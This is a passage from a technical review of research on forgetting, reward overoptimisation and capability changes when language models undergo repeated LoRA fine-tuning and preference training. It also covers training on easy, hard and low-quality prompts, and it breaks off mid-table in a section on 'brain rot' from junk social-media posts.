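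### Conflicting results from sequences of tasks

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks in a row, including judging sentiment and spotting duplicate questions. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new adapter for the next. Before testing an old task, they retrained the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, so a low score meant that the features had become less useful.

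LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but as training continued on new tasks, LoRA forgot the earlier ones faster at every rank. Training on each task added new intruder dimensions. The lowest ranks had the most intruder dimensions and forgot the most.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) found the opposite with BERT-base, a similar model. Across four tasks trained in sequence, accuracy on the earlier ones fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Pandey attributes the smaller drop with LoRA to freezing most of the network, because in a separate experiment forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95 percent of the weights were frozen.

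But the LoRA model seems to have learned little that it could forget. Its final accuracy averaged 59.5 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for full fine-tuning. Adding back the measured forgetting implies that, just after training on each task, the LoRA model averaged about 60 percent and the fully fine-tuned model about 79 percent. All four tasks have only two possible answers, and always choosing the more common one would also score about 60 percent on average.

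The learning rates probably explain much of the disagreement. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues used 0.00015 for a rank-8 adapter, 15 times their rate for full fine-tuning. Their adapters learned the tasks properly and then did more damage. Forgetting was also uneven despite Pandey's low average. In a longer sequence of six tasks, the model forgot much of one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

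Results on newer and larger models are mixed. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained Qwen3-8B first to identify what a customer wants, and then to answer questions, summarise and write chatbot responses. With full fine-tuning, accuracy on the first task fell from 99.5 percent after training on that task alone to 25.9 percent by the end of the sequence. With LoRA, it fell from 97.8 percent to 78.6 percent.

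LoRA thus preserved far more, but the model had scored 89.7 percent before training. Three later rounds of LoRA training erased the gain from the first and left the model 11 points below that score. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on a different sequence kept some of its improvement at listing follow-up tasks from a phone call. It scored 49.2 before training and 57.8 at the end, down from 65.0 with LoRA training on that task alone.

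No rank reliably prevents forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks, and *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) also predicts mathematically that forgetting grows with rank. But low ranks did worst in Shuttleworth and colleagues' sequence, and *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025) reports that higher ranks helped when a model learned one task after another. A high-rank adapter can change more of the model, but a low-rank one may have to concentrate the same change in a few strong directions.

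### English that disappeared and came back

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, show how misleading a test of a single training run can be. They used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates both text and images, and trained the same adapter first on Welsh text, then to draw in an anime style, and finally on medical abstracts.

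Training on images alone hardly affected the original model's English, with perplexity on general text rising from 13.71 to 13.78. The same kind of image training had a very different effect after the Welsh run.

| Stage | General English perplexity | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | MMLU (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.71 | 40.7 | 12.8 | 48.1 |
| After Welsh | 12.16 | 9.56 | 12.07 | 47.7 |
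| After images | 229.8 | 4,634 | 140.2 | 47.2 |
| After medicine | 12.14 | 40.80 | 8.67 | 47.7 |

After the image run, the model produced only blank space when given the start of an English sentence, but its MMLU score fell by just half a point. The scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model did not have to write anything. A developer who relied on this score would have missed a failure that anyone who typed a question would have noticed at once.

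The MMLU score and the recovery both suggest that the image run mostly hid the model's English ability instead of destroying it. Medical abstracts could hardly have retaught the model general English and the range of subjects in MMLU. Besides uncovering that ability, though, the medical run trained the model on English, and a KL penalty pulled its predictions towards those of the original model, which the researchers could still run by switching the adapter off.

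The model's performance on Welsh did not recover, and its perplexity ended almost exactly where it had been before any training. The model may therefore have lost everything it had learned from the Welsh text, and brief retraining on Welsh would help test this. When the researchers reversed the order of the two text runs, the model kept some of what it had learned from the medical text, with a final perplexity of 10.91 compared with 12.8 originally.

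In that reversed sequence, the image run raised general English perplexity from 11.87 to 1,950 and lowered MMLU from 48.1 to 44.0 percent. The last run brought MMLU back up to 46.5 percent. The damage therefore sometimes extended beyond the model's ability to write.

Reusing the adapter may have been part of the problem. A new adapter starts with B at zero, but a used one starts with two trained matrices, and a small change to either can alter the model's output immediately. Colasurdo and colleagues did not compare reusing the Welsh adapter with merging it and starting a new one, so their results can't separate the effect of reuse from the effect of having changed the weights.

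Cutting the learning rate to a fifth did not solve the problem. Welsh perplexity still rose from 9.56 to 669, and the model learned the anime style much less well. Adding a KL penalty on ordinary English text during the image run worked for general English, where perplexity ended at 13.53, with almost no loss in the anime style. Welsh perplexity still rose to 168.8, because the penalty pulled the model towards the original model, which was very poor at Welsh. This supports the idea that a penalty protects mainly the material it covers.

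### Continuing, merging or separating adapters

A developer who trains with LoRA repeatedly has three main options.

| Practice | Weights in use | Main risk | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training one adapter | W + BA | New training overwrites old learning in the same two matrices | Remove the adapter, or reload a saved copy |
| Merge each adapter before training the next | W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … | Changes accumulate in the model's main weights | Subtract saved adapters, or reload saved weights |
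| Keep adapters separate | W plus the adapter chosen for the request | The system chooses the wrong adapter | Remove or replace that adapter |

Continuing to train one adapter keeps the total rank low, but each new update has to share the same few dimensions with the old ones. A rank-1 adapter, for example, cannot hold two unrelated rank-1 changes at once. Merging allows both changes, but their combined strength could become harmful.

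None of these experiments compares all three practices on the same model and data, so they do not show whether continuing an adapter or merging it is safer. Colasurdo and colleagues' worst results came from a continued adapter, and Shuttleworth and colleagues' losses came from merged ones. The two approaches can also be combined. *Merge before Forget* (2025) folds each new task's update into a single shared adapter. *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* reports that such merging worked better when each new adapter started from the shared adapter's weights than when it started independently, so reusing trained weights is not always harmful.

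The effect of merging also depends on how strongly the developer applies each adapter's changes. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that naively merging four publicly available adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its GSM8K score by 10.5 points and its HumanEval score by 18.3. When they applied the changes at half strength, the scores were statistically indistinguishable from the original model's. They had first excluded adapters made for a different version of the model and adapters that hardly changed it, because including these inflated the measured interference by about 10 points.

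Training a separate adapter for each task gives the strongest protection against cumulative damage. *GRAFT* (2026) notes that later training then cannot overwrite an earlier adapter, and that each new task requires only one more small file. Shuttleworth and colleagues also recommend this approach.

The system must then send each request to the right adapter. Laskar and colleagues fully fine-tuned a Qwen3-8B model only for chatbot responses, and its question-answering score fell from 49.0 to 18.1. Averaging such specialized models equally with the original model raised their scores on other tasks by 6.9 points on average and lowered their scores on their own tasks by only 0.2 points. Where possible, the researchers advise retraining on all the tasks together or adding a new specialized model, rather than training one model on task after task.

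A general chatbot has no obvious way to choose among adapters from January, February and March, because all three would cover the same kinds of requests. Using only the March adapter would amount to restarting, and the model would lose any earlier improvement that the March data did not teach again. Adding all three would bring back the risks of merging.

### From separate tasks to preference updates

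Nearly all of these sequences use supervised training on clearly different tasks, whereas the hypothesis concerns small preference updates on similar mixtures of requests. Such updates should conflict less because they train much the same behaviour, so one round is less likely to erase another in the way that the image training erased Welsh. But they are also more likely to move the weights in the same direction, and Xie and Alanwar's results show that a model can tolerate this for a while and then fail suddenly.

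The closest evidence on repeated reinforcement learning with LoRA comes from the robot-control experiments in *Simple Recipe Works*. These found almost no forgetting when reinforcement learning was combined with LoRA, but severe forgetting with supervised fine-tuning. Experiments that repeat supervised fine-tuning may therefore greatly overstate the damage from repeated RLHF with LoRA, although a robot's clear success or failure is a much simpler training signal than a person's preference between two answers.

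## Experiments with repeated rounds of preference training

Most of the training sequences described so far taught a model a series of different tasks. A company that keeps updating a chatbot instead repeats preference training on much the same kinds of request, each time with new feedback. Developers have published accounts of doing this since 2022, and a few experiments have followed models through several rounds.

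### Weekly updates and the loss of rhyme

In the study by Bai and colleagues, RLHF made small models less capable but not large ones. The team updated its models about once a week for roughly five weeks. Each week, contractors compared responses from the best current models. The team added these comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, and used that reward model to train new chatbots. The reward models had been least reliable at judging the best responses, because the early comparisons included so few of them. Better chatbots wrote more good responses for people to compare.

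This resembles the schedule that alecco imagined, except that Bai and colleagues started the language model from the same point in every round, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Changes to the weights therefore did not build up from week to week, as the comparisons did. With the amount of data held constant, people preferred a model trained partly on the newer comparisons to one trained only on the early ones. Bai's team also found that RLHF made responses less varied, which would have narrowed the next week's data, so they collected responses from several versions at once.

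Meta's Llama 2 is the best-known example of a model losing some skill during repeated RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5, trained as new human comparisons arrived each week. Meta trained the first four using rejection sampling, which trains a model on its own highest-scoring responses. At first, each version was trained only on samples from the version before it, so V3 used only samples from V2. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

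The team responded by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

So repeated preference training can damage one skill while the model improves in general, but the evidence is limited. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the model's output, and they do not report whether a better prompt would have brought the rhymes back. They also do not make clear whether V3 started from V2's weights. Changing the data was enough to fix the problem, so V3 may have got worse at rhyming because V2's best samples contained few good rhymes to learn from. That could happen even if every version started from the same base model.

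### Reward overoptimisation

Developers collect new feedback in each round largely to avoid reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters because paying people to rate every response would have cost too much. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, then trained a language model to maximise a proxy's score and tracked the gold score during this training.

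The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. If a is 2 and b is 1, the score peaks at about 2.7 when d is 2.7, returns to zero when d is 7.4, and is negative after that. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better results. A stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping the training early.

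The three researchers also estimated the value of new feedback. They assumed that a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, that each round has a new reward model with the same a and b, and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, the final gold score is higher than after a single round by b × d × log k. In the example, a single round that covers a distance of 7.4 gains nothing, while two rounds of 3.7 gain about 2.6 each, or about 5.1 in total.

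On these assumptions, frequent updates with new feedback produce a better model than one long run on old feedback, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the gold score only measures how much raters would like the responses. It could rise while the model gets worse at something raters rarely ask for, or fall because the model has picked up bad habits without losing any ability.

### Four rounds, with and without restarting

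Wolf and colleagues tested repeated RLHF directly on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, using ordinary instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public testbed for simulating human feedback. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

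Overoptimisation decreased with each round when the language model was restarted every time and the proxy was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive even beyond that point. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

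The results were much worse when each round continued from the last. The researchers compared different starting points using the formula

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous result,

which averages two sets of weights. Setting η to 1 gives cumulative updating, and setting it to 0 gives restarting. Values in between keep part of what the last round taught, much like the weight averaging that Lin and colleagues recommended.

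Under cumulative updating, the model overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. A model that restarted improved every time, although its proxy reward models learned from comparisons sampled in the same way, so the difference came from the starting point. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which means the model's responses had become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes writes, so a model with few alternatives left is hard to correct even with a better reward model.

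Averaging the weights generally gave steady improvement and worked better with the larger proxies, but it did not recover the most badly overoptimised runs. Here the reference for the KL penalty moved with each round, which allowed drift to build up.

This experiment gives claim 5 some of its best support, because damage from one round persisted through later rounds with more accurate reward models. But damage was likely because the KL penalty was very weak, the models were tiny by commercial standards, and training continued long after quality had peaked. A developer that checked quality during the run would have stopped sooner, and Wolf and colleagues stress the importance of stopping early for anyone who doesn't restart. They measured quality only by the gold score, so they would not have noticed a loss of mathematical or coding ability.

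Restarting also means the model has to relearn everything in each round. This limits how far developers can improve it, so they may be tempted not to restart.

### Habits that grow from one round to the next

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's traits grow stronger when it is trained repeatedly on its own output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used rank-16 LoRA throughout. They first gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or hopelessness. They then asked it for advice on everyday matters like work and health, trained the next model on its responses, and repeated this cycle. Another language model scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points at any time from the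 fourth cycle onwards.

In most of the supervised experiments, each new model started from the original one and learned to imitate its predecessor. Traits usually stayed level or faded, and one stayed level for 20 cycles. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat responses, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait.

The researchers also repeated some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown. With new random seeds but the same first model, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait again. When they retrained the first model as well, only 1 of 170 did. Amplification in the supervised runs usually made the text less coherent. One model trained to be superstitiously optimistic ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

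In a few supervised runs, training was cumulative, with each round continuing from the last model, and the results were similar. For hopelessness, this slightly changed which runs amplified the trait but not the overall pattern. Cumulative training on documents produced no significant amplification. Continuing from the last model was therefore not enough by itself to make habits grow.

DPO gave different results. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew reliably, cynicism about people grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the amplification almost disappeared.

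A small calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose a trait has a strength of 0 in the original model and 1 in the latest, so the preferred and rejected responses differ by 1. If each cycle of DPO adds half of the current difference to the model it starts from, three cycles take the trait to 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 when training continues from the latest model, but to 0.5, 0.25 and about 0.13 when it restarts from the original each time. A stronger update that added the whole difference would keep the restarted model at 1. This may be why the only restarted runs with any amplification combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even in those runs the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

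Traits also grew under cumulative DPO when the rejected responses came from the version before the latest one. A company that repeatedly compared this month's model with last month's would be doing something similar.

The restarted DPO runs are also relevant to whether damage could pass from one release to the next through the training data. Each model's responses became the next model's preferred examples, but the traits mostly did not grow. The experiment used a fixed pool of prompts, so it did not test what happens when users stop asking for things that a model does badly.

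None of these experiments directly measured capability. The judge's coherence scores usually stayed high under cumulative DPO, but the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle. In runs with a weak KL penalty and more training data, coherence collapsed too. Roe and colleagues used no more than 160 pairs per cycle in the cumulative runs, so small LoRA updates can add up to an obvious change of style. Whether such a model would also get worse at mathematics is still unknown.

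### One run on real conversations

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its responses, but many of them reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used these replies as training data. Their method, SDPO, shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the response that came before it:

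advantage = log(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it).

For example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. If conditioning the model on the complaint cuts its probability of producing an unnecessary word from 50 to 5 percent, that word's advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. A user reply unrelated to the model's answer produces advantages close to zero, so the model learns little from it.

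The researchers trained four open models on 14,000 conversations between real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These came from WildFeedback, a set of conversations in which users corrected the model, complained or asked for changes. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from the much larger collection that WildFeedback was drawn from. This random sample is the closest match to the everyday prompts in the hypothesis. The "hard prompts" in the table are mathematics and coding prompts from a test called ArenaHard-v2.

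| Model | Conversations | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Selected | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Selected | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

With the random conversations, Qwen3-8B got slightly better at following instructions and slightly worse at hard problems. That is the pattern alecco predicted, but the drop on hard problems was only 0.6 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The other two models in the study, both versions of Olmo 3, improved slightly or stayed level on every test.

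The training method affected the model's scores far more than the prompts did. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the responses in the selected conversations, lowered its score on hard prompts from 9.0 to 3.1 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. Training the same model with SDPO on the same users' requests lowered its scores much less. Many of the imitated responses came from older, weaker models, and users had often been unhappy with the responses.

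Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, trained on user replies more selectively, using LoRA. Their method, SLIFT, divides each reply into corrections, which identify something any good answer would have needed, optional preferences, and content with no reliable training signal. One adapter is trained on the corrections. A second is used to judge, from the finished response, whether an optional improvement is worth making, so that one user's preferences don't become the default for everyone.

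After one round of training on 15,000 real interactions, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score rose from 82.6 to 86.4 percent, while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 62.3 to 62.2 percent. Ministral3-14B showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues also trained both models with SDPO through a LoRA adapter. Their SDPO results conflict with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Qwen3-8B fell to 79.8 percent on IFEval and 60.5 percent on MMLU-Pro.

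LoRA may not be the reason. Li and colleagues used a different selection of conversations and averaged the training signal over the length of each response. They also kept the original learning rate, which is low for LoRA and should have made the update gentler. Ordinary DPO with LoRA lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score by only 0.4 points. Small losses of this kind are plausible for a single LoRA update on real feedback, but they depend heavily on the details.

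In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a version of the second adapter without any examples of leaving a response alone. With this adapter switched on, Qwen3-8B scored 72.2 percent on IFEval and 59.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 84.4 and 62.2 percent with no second adapter. The drop came from a habit of making unnecessary revisions rather than a lost ability, and switching off the adapter reversed it.

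### Updating during use

Kleine Buening and colleagues also updated Qwen3-8B while it interacted with simulated users. They introduced three preferences in turn, such as a dislike of emojis, for 500 interactions each. With batches of 32, the 1,500 interactions produced about 47 cumulative updates. The model kept satisfying the earlier preferences as it learned new ones. The researchers measured only the preferences, so the experiment does not show whether the model kept the abilities it had before the updates.

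In a related experiment with Qwen3-4B, the trained model matched a simulated user's preferred style better than the original model in over 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions, or about three updates. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model's style soon reversed too. Users could therefore notice a change in style after very few updates, and further training can undo it.

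Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one set of interactions, used the updated model to collect another, and trained it again. With SLIFT, its score on a test of similar tasks rose from 49.2 to 53.1 after the first round and 54.9 after the second. With SDPO, it rose to 50.1 and then 50.6. The researchers did not repeat the general tests after the second round.

In *COPE*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) did check general capability after many updates. Their system learns a short set of numbers to represent each user's preferences to a shared model. They updated Qwen3-1.7B 51 times, each time after one interaction with each of 256 simulated users. The updates were cumulative, but the KL penalty always measured distance from the original model. When users left no feedback, the model predicted their ratings and was trained on those predictions.

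| Test | Before | After 51 updates |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring | 61.7 ± 2.1 | 62.7 ± 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 68.7 ± 1.3 | 69.4 ± 1.3 |
| MMLU | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 59.9 ± 0.4 |

All three changes are within the margins of error. This is the strongest evidence here against claim 5, but Cao and colleagues used protections that a careless developer might leave out. Besides fixing the KL reference, they multiplied the reward for pleasing the user by 1 if the response completed the task and by 0 if it did not, so a response in exactly the right style earned nothing if it left out part of the answer.

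### Whether the experiments are long enough

The table compares the studies on the points that matter most for the hypothesis.

| Study | Rounds or updates | Starting point | LoRA | General capability tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Weekly for about five weeks | Restarted | No | Yes, but not for each update |
| Touvron and colleagues | 5 versions | Unclear | No | Informal finding about rhyme |
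| Wolf and colleagues | 4 rounds | Both, compared | Unclear | No |
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Up to 20 cycles | Mostly restarted | Yes | No |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | At least 4 cycles | Both, compared | Yes | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, real conversations | 1 run | Existing open models | Unclear | Yes |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, simulated users | About 47 updates | Cumulative | Unclear | No |
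| Li and colleagues | 2 rounds | Cumulative | Yes | Only after a single round |
| Cao and colleagues | 51 updates | Cumulative | Unclear | Yes |

None of these studies clearly combines cumulative preference training, LoRA, many rounds and tests of general capability. Cao and colleagues come closest, and their 51 updates would amount to about a year of weekly releases. Their results rule out the steady loss of 0.3 points per update considered earlier, but not a much slower decline. If we treat the two MMLU scores as independent, the loss could be up to about 1.3 points, or 0.025 per update. The loss on GSM8K could be nearly 3 points.

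The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much training a model has received. Cao and colleagues made 51 updates using about 13,000 interactions in total. In a single run on real conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 interactions twice, in over 3,000 small steps. A company's weekly update could be smaller than either or far larger. Total KL divergence from the original model would be a better basis for comparison, but most of these teams did not report it.

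Even stable scores over 51 updates would not guarantee that the next 51 were safe. Su and Zhang's work on margins and Xie and Alanwar's on stronger LoRA updates both suggest that a model can look stable and then fail suddenly. To settle claim 5, an experiment would have to continue long after scores appear stable, measure margins as well as scores, and train a restarted model on the same feedback for comparison.

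## Experiments on easy, hard and low-quality training prompts

Experiments give only limited support to alecco's idea that training on simple prompts makes a model simpler. Training on easy problems often improves a model's performance on hard problems less than training on hard problems does, but it seldom makes the model much worse at them. The responses a model learns to prefer seem to matter more than the difficulty of the prompts.

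### What counts as a simple prompt

A 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, summarised in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, found that people mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Practical guidance made up 29 percent of use and seeking information 24 percent, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, and more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work. Only 4.2 percent involved programming, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

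These figures only partly support claim 3. Practical guidance includes tutoring, which might cover long division or quantum mechanics. A developer could also select the harder messages for training. Even a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 4,200 about programming.

A "simple" prompt might be short, easy, repetitive or poorly written, and a prompt can have any of these properties without the others. "What is the fortieth digit of the square root of 7?" is short but hard to answer without a calculator. A request to correct the spelling in a long report is easy but not short. Thousands of requests for cover letters may be similar, but writing a good cover letter takes skill. A message full of typos may describe a difficult legal problem.

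People are also poor judges of which questions are easy for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models to measure difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then uses the gap between them to calculate the chance of a correct answer. The formula is the same one that links reward scores to human preferences. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with these estimates. Longer answers went with harder questions on the MATH test (a correlation of 0.56) but with slightly easier ones on MMLU-Pro (−0.28). A developer therefore can't reliably find easy prompts by choosing short ones.

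### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data. They tested models on hard questions only and calculated

(score with easy data − score with no data) / (score with hard data − score with no data).

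If a model scores 50 percent on hard questions with no training data, 58 with easy data and 60 with hard data, easy data has provided 80 percent of the benefit of hard data. Any positive percentage means that easy data made the model better at hard questions, provided that hard data did too.

The result was usually between 70 and 100 percent. Many of the experiments only placed solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. But the range was the same on three of four datasets when the researchers trained Llama-2-70B on 160 examples with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. On the fourth, GSM8K, easy problems helped less with solving hard ones.

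Very easy data worked less well. On college science and mathematics questions, the benefit fell from 74 percent with eighth-grade examples to 57 percent with third-grade ones. But people label easy questions more accurately. In one simulation, easy data was the better choice once 10 percent of its labels were wrong, compared with 20 percent of the labels for hard data.

Hase and colleagues think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. But they used Llama-2-70B, a base model, and a finished chatbot would have less to gain from such examples.

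Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, came closer to testing the hypothesis because they used reinforcement learning and DPO. They treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH test as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. In six runs, they further trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from solutions to easy problems, on easy problems alone. They used PPO, repeated DPO or a method in which the model learns from its own correct answers.

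Training on easy problems raised accuracy on easy problems by 5.0 to 13.8 points. On hard problems, results ranged from a 0.4-point loss to a 1.9-point gain. The test had about 262 hard problems, so the 0.4-point loss was a single problem. Easy training therefore did little to improve the model's ability to solve hard problems, but didn't noticeably damage it.

Adding hard problems did not always help. In one DPO run, it lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9 to 10.7 percent. The reward model in that run was trained only on easy problems, so it may have scored solutions to hard ones incorrectly. PPO with the same kind of reward raised accuracy to 16.0 percent.

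Kordi and colleagues disagree that easy data transfers so well. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. The models improved most on questions about as difficult as those they were trained on. Accuracy fell as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widened, sometimes below the model's score before training. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on groups of similar difficulty but got worse on the harder half. Training on the hardest questions could also make a model worse at easy ones.

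They suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because many questions people call easy are hard for models. Their finer groups also allowed larger gaps in difficulty. This is the best evidence that easy training data can damage performance on hard problems, but it comes from supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, which usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The training method may explain much of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method tested except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and that GRPO did best. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train five models, each on a different level of difficulty. The models trained on easy problems did not improve much on hard ones, though those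 trained on hard problems could still solve easy ones.

### Easy and hard problems in the same training run

A developer that trains on real requests will have a mixture of easy and hard ones. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that the easy problems can reduce how many hard problems a model learns to solve. They chose 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, and trained it with reinforcement learning on these alone or together with 256 problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first but levelled off sooner and ended up solving fewer of them. Adding problems that it solved about 60 percent of the time instead hurt its progress on the hard problems even more.

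The researchers attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving answers that already earn rewards and neglects problems that haven't earned any yet. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem sped it up slightly at first.

Ray interference can prevent a model from gaining an ability, but Qu and colleagues did not show that it removes an existing one, because the model could not solve the hard problems to begin with. A chatbot affected by it might fall behind its competitors without becoming worse than its earlier version.

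Easy problems do not always prevent improvement on other problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also reports that models learn easy prompts fastest and leave hard ones behind. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the success rate rose from 44 to 77 percent on tasks left out of training and from 44 to 74 percent on tasks used for training, so most of the improvement on a task came from training on other tasks.

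The exact difficulty of training prompts may not matter much if the training signal is good. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models to match a stronger model's predictions on text the trained models had written themselves. Models trained on grade-school arithmetic and models trained on extremely hard mathematics both improved substantially, and their average scores ended less than two points apart. The paper still recommends using a range of difficulties. The order may not matter either, since *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage from starting with easy problems over a random order.

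### When difficult examples do the damage

In some experiments, hard examples caused more forgetting than easy ones. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a model that processes text and images was trained to classify pictures. Supervised fine-tuning on hard pictures raised accuracy on the same kind of picture by 7.08 percent but lowered it by 14.07 percent on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects. The model learned less from easy pictures, but its performance on unfamiliar kinds of picture stayed stable.

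Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that difficult examples can also harm preference training. They split a set of preference pairs in half, trained models with DPO on one half, and measured how badly the models predicted preferences in the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the whole process three times. They classified the pairs with the highest average error as difficult.

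Across four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including the difficult preference pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4 percent. Leaving them out of DPO training, a method called Selective DPO, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent compared with ordinary DPO. Wrong labels did not seem to be the main cause, because reversing the preferences in the most difficult 40 percent of pairs did not help. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64 percent for a model with 3 billion weights and 81 percent for one with 14 billion.

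Difficulty here means how hard it is to compare two responses, not how hard the prompt is, so this contradicts alecco less directly than it seems to. Two birthday poems of nearly equal quality could form a difficult pair, and a correct proof could form an easy pair with an obviously broken one. The win rates also do not measure general capability.

### The brain-rot experiment

The best-known evidence that trivial text can damage a model comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They trained four chat models on posts from Twitter, now called X, and compared the effects of junk posts with those of an equal amount of better material. They defined junk in two ways:

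- **By engagement:** junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **By quality:** GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims, and high-quality writing. It agreed with human judges 76 percent of the time.

The engagement experiment used about 1.2 million tokens of each kind of post. After training on the posts, every model received brief instruction training so that it would still answer questions. The table shows scores for Llama3-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, with step-by-step reasoning, and on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. After instruction training alone, the model scored 77.2 on ARC-Challenge and 93.9 on RULER.

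| Share of junk posts | ARC, junk by engagement | RULER, junk by engagement | ARC, junk by quality | RULER, junk by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
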